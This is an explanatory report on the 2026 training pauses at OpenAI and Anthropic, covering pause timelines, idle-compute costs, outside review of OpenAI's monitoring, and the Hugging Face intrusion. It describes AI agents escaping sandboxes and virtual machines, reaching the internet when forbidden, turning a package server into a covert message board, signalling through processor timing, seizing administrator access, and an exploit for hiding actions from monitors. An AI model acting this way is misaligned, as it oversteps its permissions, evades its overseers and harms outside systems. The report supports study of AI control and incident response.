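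Sources disagree on when the wider pause began. In its incident report, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, but it did not give a date. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* puts the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. 北京商报 gives the same Friday for the announcement. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the whole pause to 20 September. That matches OpenAI's later count, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as resuming on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began.

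OpenAI most likely stopped one run on 20 September and the others within the next five days, so the wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. The 11-day figure is measured from the end of the run stopped on 20 September, which never restarted, to when other runs resumed.

The accounts also differ on the cause. KQED connects the pause to the government websites, while OpenAI's report connects it to the chatbot incident. Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. Both conditions concern the research environment, which supports OpenAI's version.

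### What the September pause covered

OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped, including any pretraining. If it applies to all three activities, a pretraining run could have continued, because pretraining uses no tools. Business Standard reported a pause of all training.

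The October announcement makes the second reading more plausible. OpenAI said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, and didn't mention pretraining. The August posts similarly name RL runs, evaluations and Astra workloads, though OpenAI once refers more loosely to "certain frontier training". So it seems no pretraining run stopped in either month, though OpenAI hasn't ruled it out. This would fit the danger OpenAI faced, which came from models using tools.

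ChatGPT and the API ran as normal for customers, according to 北京商报. There was probably an exception inside the company too. OpenAI tested its repaired defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of them, which is inference with tools. The news reports don't name the models behind these agents. They may have been weaker models that the pause didn't cover, or OpenAI may have made an exception for security work. Either choice is sensible, but it means that the pause on "all inference with tool-use" had limits that outsiders couldn't see.

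### The restart on 1 October

OpenAI resumed on 1 October and announced this about three weeks later, on 23 October. The company now trains its frontier models without internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents practise in an "offline world" made up of a stored, indexed copy of web pages, along with browsers and coding tools that have no live connection. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation.

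Working offline was only partly new. The agent that escaped in September was already using a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI's safety case (its written argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The new step was to search for the remaining openings. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept a few connections to services for metrics, logging and authentication. In Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI reports that its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". They also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate agents from the physical one. Agents that OpenAI had isolated from each other communicated by timing how quickly a shared processor loaded data.

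OpenAI patched these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and added checks for agents that try to cooperate. It also improved its shutdown systems, according to Asianet Newsable, which seems a direct response to the failed automatic stop. Frontier training is to stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI didn't describe what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget.

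### Anthropic's evaluations and environments

On 23 July Anthropic stopped cybersecurity evaluations of its models by outside organisations, and for several weeks in the summer it paused its higher-risk RL environments. It disclosed the training pause around the start of September. Nolan described it then as a pause in training unreleased models after two incidents made public in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

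The two halts deal with different parts of the problem. The harm occurred during evaluations. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, which 北京商报 attributes to faulty network isolation in tests run with outside partners. Halting those tests removed the immediate danger. But a model's readiness to attack a real system to finish a task may come from its training, and both companies pointed to their RL environments as a source of the trouble. A model that earns a high score by cheating in training can learn to cheat elsewhere, so pausing the worst environments gives engineers a chance to fix the scoring.

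Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. According to Nolan, the transfers began in April, well before the pause, so they are poor evidence of what the pause achieved, although 北京商报 presents them as a response to the escapes. Other changes address escapes more directly. Anthropic's computing clusters now block most outgoing internet traffic by default, and a new system scans a model's actions during a task, ends the task if the model seems to be trying to escape, and alerts a person.

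### Which of these were pauses

Few of the 2026 halts clearly meet the strict definition of a pause, which is stopping a run that has begun and can resume from a checkpoint.

| Halt | Began | Ended | Length | Type of halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work that missed the new requirements | 7 August | job by job; many jobs still stopped on 18 August | no single figure | pause of some jobs |
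| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | by about 4 August | by 18 August | two weeks | pause |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | not reported | 28 August | probably over three weeks | pause or delayed start |
| OpenAI: the run that reached a chatbot | 20 September | never resumed | permanent | cancellation |
| OpenAI: other work on its most capable models | 20 to 25 September | 1 October | 6 to 11 days | pause |
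| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations | 23 July | not reported | not reported | halt of testing |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | not reported | apparently by the end of August | several weeks | partial pause |

OpenAI described its largest run inconsistently. In August it called the run "planned" and "on hold", which suggests that it hadn't begun. In September it said that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". OpenAI may have begun the run, stopped it at a checkpoint and continued from there. Or it may have finished the preparations but not started the run, which would be a delay rather than a pause.

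A delayed start pushes back the schedule and leaves machines free for other work, but it doesn't test whether a developer can stop a large RL run halfway and resume it. So the events of 28 August may not be evidence that OpenAI can do this.

OpenAI cancelled the run that reached the chatbot and said it would not resume training that model, even though the scoring already penalised the behaviour correctly. 北京商报 reports that a new run with additional alignment training would replace it. Cancelling an RL run wastes much less compute than cancelling a pretraining run, because the new run can start from the same pretrained weights.

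Anthropic may not have stopped any runs. An RL run usually draws its tasks from many environments, so a developer can remove the dangerous ones and keep training on the rest. The model would then get less practice at certain skills, and someone watching the cluster might see no change. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic froze the configuration of some environments and paused non-essential training, which is somewhat broader than removing environments, but it doesn't explain how the company decided which training was essential.

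The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, also in September, doesn't belong in the table. OpenAI withheld the model because it wasn't ready and needed more training. The separate pause may have stopped that training for as long as the pause lasted.

### Why restarting took days or weeks

OpenAI could have restarted the same programs within an hour of any of these halts, but they would have run in the environments that had just failed. The company therefore restarted each workload only after changing its environment and checking the change, one workload at a time.

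OpenAI described the process in its August post. After the July incident, it halted tool-using inference in its research clusters. It restored a limited, safer way to execute code "fairly quickly" and reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some ran under the new controls without trouble, and others needed further changes. Workloads that run model-written code needed a stronger sandbox. The new network controls had to ensure that a breach of one workload or supporting service would not open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. Engineers also had to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active whether or not anyone needs them.

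Suppose a developer has 60 workloads to move to the new environment. Each takes two days to move and one to test, and five teams work in parallel. The first five workloads are running again after 3 days and the last five after 36. After two weeks only 20 are running, so the company could truthfully announce that research has resumed while most of it is still stopped. This would explain how OpenAI could describe, on 18 August, a pause that had apparently ended while many Astra workloads were still waiting. OpenAI put its safety and alignment workloads first in the queue.

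Adding teams would shorten this but wouldn't help much with faults that several workloads share. If testing finds a hole in a logging service that all 60 workloads use, every team has to wait for the repair, and some will have to test again. Nobody can schedule such repairs in advance. During its September red-teaming, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but no new version had come out because nobody knew then that the bug was a security problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

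A developer that will resume training only when certain conditions are met can't know at the start how long the pause will last, so a fixed length like "two weeks" is an odd way to describe a safety pause. In September, OpenAI set conditions and gave no date, and the pause turned out to be shorter than the one in August. It may have been shorter because the August work had already moved many workloads to stricter environments, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

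### What METR and Redwood Research checked

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside in 2026. They published a summary on 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced its restart, but their work was not an outside check on that decision.

The external review of OpenAI's monitoring system can't have covered the September escape. It ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined the system as it existed up to 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises, accompanied, using devices that OpenAI supplied. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff.

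In three weeks, two researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitors, and a way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to do, in principle, anything the person running them had permission to do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also describes two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic inside OpenAI from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

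That last estimate affects how fast OpenAI can stop a run, because the 30-minute rule starts with an alert and activity that the monitors don't cover triggers none. In July, they did not cover between 6% and 25% of this traffic. The share may have fallen since, because OpenAI was expanding the system while the researchers were there, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The two organisations also agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expect later reviews to be more transparent.

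### Restraint, and who decides

Both companies treat the pauses as a sign that developers can slow themselves down. OpenAI cited the two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Forlini, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and between countries. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Both had endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed.

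The pauses delayed frontier research while the two companies were competing and each feared losing customers to the other. The Astra halt followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had already committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. The September pause uncovered real flaws in the connected services, and without the red-teaming OpenAI would have continued training models alongside those flawed services.

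Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes of pace "a good first step". He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Someone posting as Roon, who is widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wished the next pause would come before a loss of control instead of after one.

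The strongest evidence for the critics is how the August pause turned out. OpenAI wrote the new requirements, judged that its large RL run met them and restarted it on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, an agent in a training run reached the outside world through a gap that the company's safety case had assumed did not exist. It may not have been the same run, and an outside reviewer might also have missed the gap. But nobody outside the company had been in a position to find it, and as far as the public record shows, nobody outside was in a position to find such gaps before the 1 October restart either.

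The scope of each pause also depends on terms that only the companies can interpret, such as "most capable" and "higher-risk". A company can also withdraw its own promise. According to Axios, Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued. If accepted, that argument supports coordinated pauses, which Anthropic now asks for, but it also gives any single company a standing reason to end its own pause early.

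OpenAI told the press in September that it expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. Anthropic, which announced a delay to pretraining in November, will also judge for itself whether safety has progressed enough to end the delay.

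## What an idle cluster costs

OpenAI kept paying for its chips while it paused RL training for two weeks in August 2026. People who doubt that developers will ever stop for long tend to cite this kind of expense. Estimating it takes only multiplication, but the result depends heavily on what the chips do during the pause and what the company loses by finishing a model late.

### The formula and an example

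A pause costs a company

(chips × hours × price per chip-hour) − value of other work moved onto the chips + cost of delay.

The cost of a pause starts with the rent on the stopped chips, minus the value of anything useful the company gets out of them in the meantime. It also includes the effects of finishing the model later, such as delayed sales and customers who leave for a rival.

Suppose a company stops 100,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each. The idle chips cost $6 million a day (100,000 × 24 × $2.50), or $84 million over two weeks.

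That price is about right for NVIDIA's H100, a chip from its older Hopper generation. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys the rental market, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.10 to $2.70 for one-year contracts in April 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for completed rentals in October. Short rentals and newer chips cost much more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. SpaceX, which also rents out chips, was cutting its prices for the newer Blackwell generation in November, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*.

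| Chip and type of rental | Price per hour | 100,000 chips for two weeks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $2.50 | $84 million | middle of the range from SemiAnalysis |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $92 million | EconoTimes |
| H100, on demand | $4.50 | $151 million | Asianet Newsable |
| Blackwell, offered for early 2027 | about $5 | $168 million | IT之家 |
| Blackwell B300, on demand | $9.50 | $319 million | Asianet Newsable |
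| Blackwell, small clusters at short notice | $10 to $12 | $336 million to $403 million | IT之家 |

The costs in the bottom rows are too high for a large developer, because nobody rents 100,000 chips by the hour. The cost of idling a frontier cluster of Blackwell chips is probably closer to the figure in the $168 million row.

A pause adds almost nothing to that month's bills, since the rent is due anyway. The loss comes later, when the unfinished run occupies the cluster for two extra weeks and delays the next project. The cost of delay should therefore cover only the paused model, because adding the next model's delay would count the same two weeks of chips twice.

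### Costs that continue and costs that fall

A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value. Accountants usually spread the purchase price evenly over the equipment's useful life, often six years for GPUs, and call the yearly charge depreciation. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network, depreciation would be about $18 a day per chip, or $1.8 million a day for 100,000 chips, whether they run or not.

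The same chips would rent for $6 million a day, so idling them costs the owner more than its accounts show. The gap was unusually wide in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% above the level implied by six-year depreciation, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Companies that rent chips are tied to long contracts and pay whether or not they use the machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes AI developers signing for four or five years at a time, in blocks of 24,000 to 48,000 Blackwell chips or more. Renters can stop paying only when a contract comes up for renewal, as Anthropic may do with a cluster of about 50,000 H200s (a later Hopper chip), according to IT之家.

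Salaries continue too. If the staff who work on a run cost $365 million a year, that adds $1 million a day. The staff are rarely idle, though. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had engineers work on security while runs were stopped.

Electricity is the only large cost that falls when a cluster is idle, and the saving is small compared with the rent. Meta's 150 MW site with 83,000 GPUs needs about 1.8 kW per GPU, so 100,000 GPUs would draw 180 MW. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a day's power costs about $260,000, or 4% of the daily rent. Idle machines still use some power, so the saving is less than that, and if the rent includes power, the cloud provider keeps the saving.

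### Finding other work for the chips

How much a pause costs depends a good deal on how many of the chips the company can use for something else, and on how much that work is worth to it. For the 100,000-chip example over two weeks:

| Share of chips put to other use | Other work worth the full rent | Other work worth half the rent |
|---|---|---|
| none | $84 million | $84 million |
| 25% | $63 million | $74 million |
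| 50% | $42 million | $63 million |
| 80% | $17 million | $50 million |
| all | nothing | $42 million |

The table assumes an instant switch. If clearing the cluster and setting up the new work took three days, those days would cost the full $18 million, and the 80% case would cost $31 million instead of $17 million. For a pause of two or three days, switching to other work is hardly worth the effort.

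Hardware is one of several limits on the switch, because a company that moves old training chips to serving customers will get fewer answers from each than it would from a new chip. Training can be good value on H100s, but SemiAnalysis notes that the largest models answer requests most efficiently on big Blackwell systems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, can serve eight times as much agentic work as an H200. The estimate is for a model that keeps a very long stretch of earlier text in memory, as agents do. In a test with one real model, the GB300 managed only about half of what Epoch had calculated, so the true gap may be smaller.

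Chips that produce fewer answers can still be valuable when chips are scarce. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), customers renewing contracts for Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

Network security is probably a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes perimeters that now cut whole research clusters off from the internet. A cluster that serves customers needs a connection to them, so to run ChatGPT on a sealed training cluster for two weeks, OpenAI would have to open the cluster, then seal and test it again before training resumed.

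The reason for a pause can also rule out other obvious uses for the idle chips. Small RL experiments are a natural choice, but they run in the same kind of environment as the large run, and in August the environments were the problem. Pretraining uses no tools, so it would have been safer in this respect. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going but hasn't said whether it moved any of the freed chips to pretraining.

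A company could in principle sublet its idle cluster, and SemiAnalysis heard in early 2026 of companies dividing up rented clusters and subletting the parts. But most rentals run for at least six months, and a company that hopes to resume within weeks can offer only short ones. Subletting would also give outsiders access to a site that may hold the weights the company is worried about. And the people who could set up the new work are busy with repairs during a safety pause.

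### The bill beside revenue and spending

Anthropic is the easier company to measure because in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares in the United States. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The two-week bill of $84 million is about eleven hours of revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, so the bill is about 0.01% of that commitment.

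Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity arrives, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $100 million a day to one supplier. If a pause idled all of that capacity for two weeks, it would cost $1.4 billion, or nearly eight days of third-quarter revenue.

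Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that customers can leave whenever they like. This combination is a serious weakness if sales slow down. A pause in training doesn't reduce sales straight away, because customers keep using the models already on offer, but withdrawing a model would reduce revenue the same day.

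The public figures for OpenAI are vaguer. The company doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. So investors are in effect paying for its idle chips.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate than the rent and can be much larger. Suppose that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or about $18 million a day, and that half of this is left after the cost of serving customers. A two-week delay then costs $128 million. If the model's successor also slips by two weeks, most of that money is delayed rather than lost.

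Customers who leave for good cost more still. If 1% of Anthropic's revenue went to a rival during the pause and stayed there, the company would lose about $670 million of revenue in the first year. The cost of a pause depends mostly on this share, which is the part outsiders can estimate least well. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it is zero, 1% or 5%.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. It was referring to everything involved in meeting the standards, including engineering work, moves to new environments and lost time, which would include more than the two weeks of stopped RL runs. In November, OpenAI repeated that its requirements slow the release of models, again without a figure.

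The only outside estimate is narrower, covering the compute OpenAI used to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours running models over more than 7 billion log entries. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three infrastructure experts valued this compute at between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini considered $7 million a safe bet. The range works out to $1.33 per GPU-hour at the low end, for Hopper chips, and $5 at the high end, for Blackwells. The low figure is well under the market rent for an H100, presumably because OpenAI has negotiated better terms.

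Three million GPU-hours would keep the 100,000-chip cluster busy for 30 hours. Forlini notes that OpenAI may have spent nothing extra and used chips from its research budget. In that case the investigation is an example of the formula's second term, because it used some of the chips freed by stopping research.

Monitoring will probably cost OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a short piece of text). When they find something worrying, they pass it to automated investigators that need much more compute. The percentage varies a lot between workloads, perhaps partly because some set off the detectors more often.

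An RL run on 100,000 chips might use 60,000 to run copies of the model and the rest to update the weights. Monitoring would then need the equivalent of 12,000 more chips, which cost $720,000 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour. After 117 days, the monitoring would have cost as much as leaving the whole cluster idle for two weeks. Over a year, the monitoring would cost $263 million. OpenAI is absorbing the cost of monitoring instead of passing it on to customers, according to The Next Web.

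### The argument that pauses are too expensive to be credible

Sceptics about pauses make an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Idle chips cost a great deal of money.
2. Rivals gain ground while a company pauses.
3. Investors punish delay.
4. Therefore a company won't pause, or won't pause for long enough to matter, whatever it has promised.

The premise about idle chips is weakest for pauses like those of 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its RL work for weeks, but kept other work going and found uses for at least some of the chips. The rent is a minor expense for a company with revenue of over $100 million a day. The premise gets stronger as pauses last longer and leave more chips idle. Six months' rent is $1.1 billion for the 100,000 chips in the example and $18.6 billion for all the capacity that Anthropic is renting from SpaceX, which is more than Anthropic's revenue for the whole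 third quarter.

The premise about rivals matters most, and in August the rivals did carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* draws a similar contrast with Meta.

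Yet OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by pausing. thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when both of OpenAI's RL pauses took place, partly because Astra, the model whose release OpenAI had slowed, was so impressive. This is decent evidence that customers forgive a short delay, though revenue in that quarter came from models trained before or around the pauses, and any lasting damage would show up later. Anthropic also had other problems, including unpopular versions of its Opus model. It had stopped some RL work that summer too, so the quarter doesn't compare a company that paused with one that didn't.

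Anthropic's prospectus offers a better case for the premise. On thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI systems improve their own successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If AI speeds up research in this way, a company that loses two weeks stays two weeks behind, but the gap in capability between its models and its rivals' grows every month. A two-week delay that hardly mattered in 2024 could therefore decide who wins customers in 2027.

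Anthropic relied on the same premise in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its models advanced beyond its ability to control them. It argued that careless rivals would gain ground during a pause and that this would harm the public, and it did not cite lost sales or idle chips.

The argument that a pause helps less careful rivals has some merit, but it depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the rivals are. A company a few weeks ahead of a careless competitor can stop for a few weeks and still be level. The argument could also be used against almost any pause, since there will nearly always be someone less careful. By October, according to thezvi, Anthropic was telling investors that it would bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

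Anthropic's actions were less consistent. It paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer, and in November it delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. Leaving 100,000 chips completely idle for those six weeks would have cost $252 million, a little under a day and a half of revenue. No rival had promised to stop in return. So a company that has abandoned its promise to pause alone can still choose to do so when it judges that best.

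The sceptics have a point about credibility, though one can also read the two voluntary pauses in Anthropic's favour, as a sign that the promise was unnecessary. As far as anyone can tell, the company could afford those pauses, so they don't show what it would do when pausing is expensive. With a promise, outsiders would know that in advance.

Investors value a company less when its growth slows. According to thezvi, prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% on the news that its revenue had grown by 45% in three months, which was slower than before. Four percent of just the $141 billion it has raised would be $5.6 billion, far more than the rent on any cluster. A pause long enough to slow growth would presumably lower the company's value too.

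Recklessness can also put off investors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares in 2026. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face break-in to affect its first share price directly. Anthropic's prospectus contains a warning that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit. Losing staff matters to investors too, because they are largely paying for an AI company's researchers. Several senior safety people had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause.

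OpenAI paused twice in one quarter, so the conclusion that companies will not pause is false. The record better fits the milder conclusion that they won't pause for long enough to matter, since the pauses of 2026 were short and partial, and customers noticed little. Freedman expected the length of pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check its own models' alignment. If he is right, cost has more influence on when a company restarts than on whether it stops.

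### A pause by one company and a pause by all

If every leading developer paused together, each would still pay for its idle chips and sell its new model late. But customers would have no better model to switch to, so the largest and least certain part of the cost, the $670 million a year in the example above, would mostly disappear. Anthropic can therefore consistently call a pause by one company pointless and a joint pause desirable.

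A joint pause would make the chips harder to reuse. One company can move 80,000 chips to customer service without much effect on the market. If five companies did it in the same week, the price of serving a request would fall, and so would the value of the work those chips do. In the 100,000-chip example, cutting that value to half the rent raises the two-week cost from $17 million to $50 million per company. Rents can move that quickly. SpaceX cut its short-notice price for Blackwells by 20% to 35% in one step.

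Leaving a cluster idle is a small price for removing the competition. It is harder to agree on a pause and check that everyone is keeping to it. Any company that kept training while the others stopped would win their customers, so each needs a way to check that the rest have stopped. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented three proposals for pacing the industry to his staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get the leading developers to agree on one.

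OpenAI tried to start the checking in November by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Altman hoped the industry could agree on common limits based on it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi acknowledges that publishing showed competitors where OpenAI stands, a real disadvantage that it chose to accept alone. But he also points out that companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity measures only pretraining. A limit based on it would not have detected either of OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn, because both stopped RL.

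## Stopping models that a developer uses internally

Pausing a training run does not stop the trained models that a developer's own staff already use every day. Stopping those can take more than a week, even though no customers need warning and the machines all belong to the company or its cloud provider. In July 2026 OpenAI had to do this urgently after agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI shut down the test about a day after an alert went off, but the behaviour behind the alert had already been going on for weeks. Ten days after the alert, the company was still shutting down a checkpoint it had missed.

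### Why internal use is hard to stop

A training run usually has one team in charge and one list of machines, while a model in internal use can have dozens of users who don't know about each other. One team may test it, another may have it write code, and a third may use its answers to train a smaller model. Each may keep its own copy of the weights, and the copies may be different checkpoints of the same model. A complete list of copies is tedious to keep and has no daily use, so a company may discover the gaps in its list only when it needs to shut everything down.

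Agents make stopping a model harder because they work unattended and in large numbers. On 8 July, OpenAI started a set of experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents hold credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that give them access to other systems. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the server that supplied their software packages. Revoking a shared credential cuts off every job that relies on it, including the harmless ones, which gives responders a reason to hesitate.

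Even after an agent ends, programs it started on other machines can keep running, accounts it created stay open, and tokens it obtained work until they expire or someone cancels them. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens valid for a year, according to the company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A full halt of internal use therefore has six steps:

1. End the processes, including the programs that agents have started elsewhere and any software that relaunches them.
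2. Revoke the credentials, both those the company issued and those the agents found or made for themselves.
3. Restrict the weights, so that nobody can start the model again from a forgotten copy.
4. Block new runs, because scheduled jobs, and colleagues who haven't heard the news, will otherwise launch more.
5. Rebuild the affected machines from a clean copy. An agent with administrator rights could have changed anything on them, and repairing only the visible damage is a gamble.
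6. Check for leftovers, inside the company and on other people's systems.

The order of the steps is flexible, but blocking new runs is probably worth doing first, since it is quick and stops the problem from growing while people argue about the rest. Responders also need to copy files before deleting them, as OpenAI's case showed.

### Signs in May and June

The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies for customers, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity in the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The agents got out of their isolated environment by exploiting flaws in the server that supplied software packages.

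Similar things had happened during training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were soon using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some of them had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

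On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, correctly identified the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the staff may have seen the scanning as expected behavior in a hacking test.

By then the agents were sending so much traffic through the package server that it failed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC) and found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

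The stop and restart went well, but the agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, at most a day after the tests resumed, and had a new message board by that afternoon. The rebuild had wiped the old board but had not changed the model, so it could not remove any habit that training had put into the weights. OpenAI notes that the agents that found the new method had trained during the weeks when the old board existed.

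The people in charge on 5 July had missed what the other team saw in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to them. They fixed a broken server and a security flaw, which was reasonable given how they understood the problem, but they didn't know that the agents had a history of finding ways around such fixes.

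### The attack and the alert

On 11 July at 04:38, an agent first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (here, groups of ordinary servers managed together). About 700 agents eventually took part.

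Hugging Face ended the attack on its side without knowing whose agents they were. It counted about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 13 July, according to its own account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The last came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after the first disclosure. The security team's response may not fully explain why the attack ended, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

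When Hugging Face cut off the agents, it protected only its own systems, and their activity inside OpenAI's network continued for six more days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI had blocked all new launches of the test by the end of 20 July.

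The four intervals, counted from the first unauthorised internet access, look like this:

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 26 May, 18:24 | 19 July, 12:03 | almost 54 days |
| Deciding | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Executing | 19 July, 17:37 | some time on 20 July | between 6 and 30 hours |
| Confirming | 20 July | 29 July at the earliest | 9 days or more |

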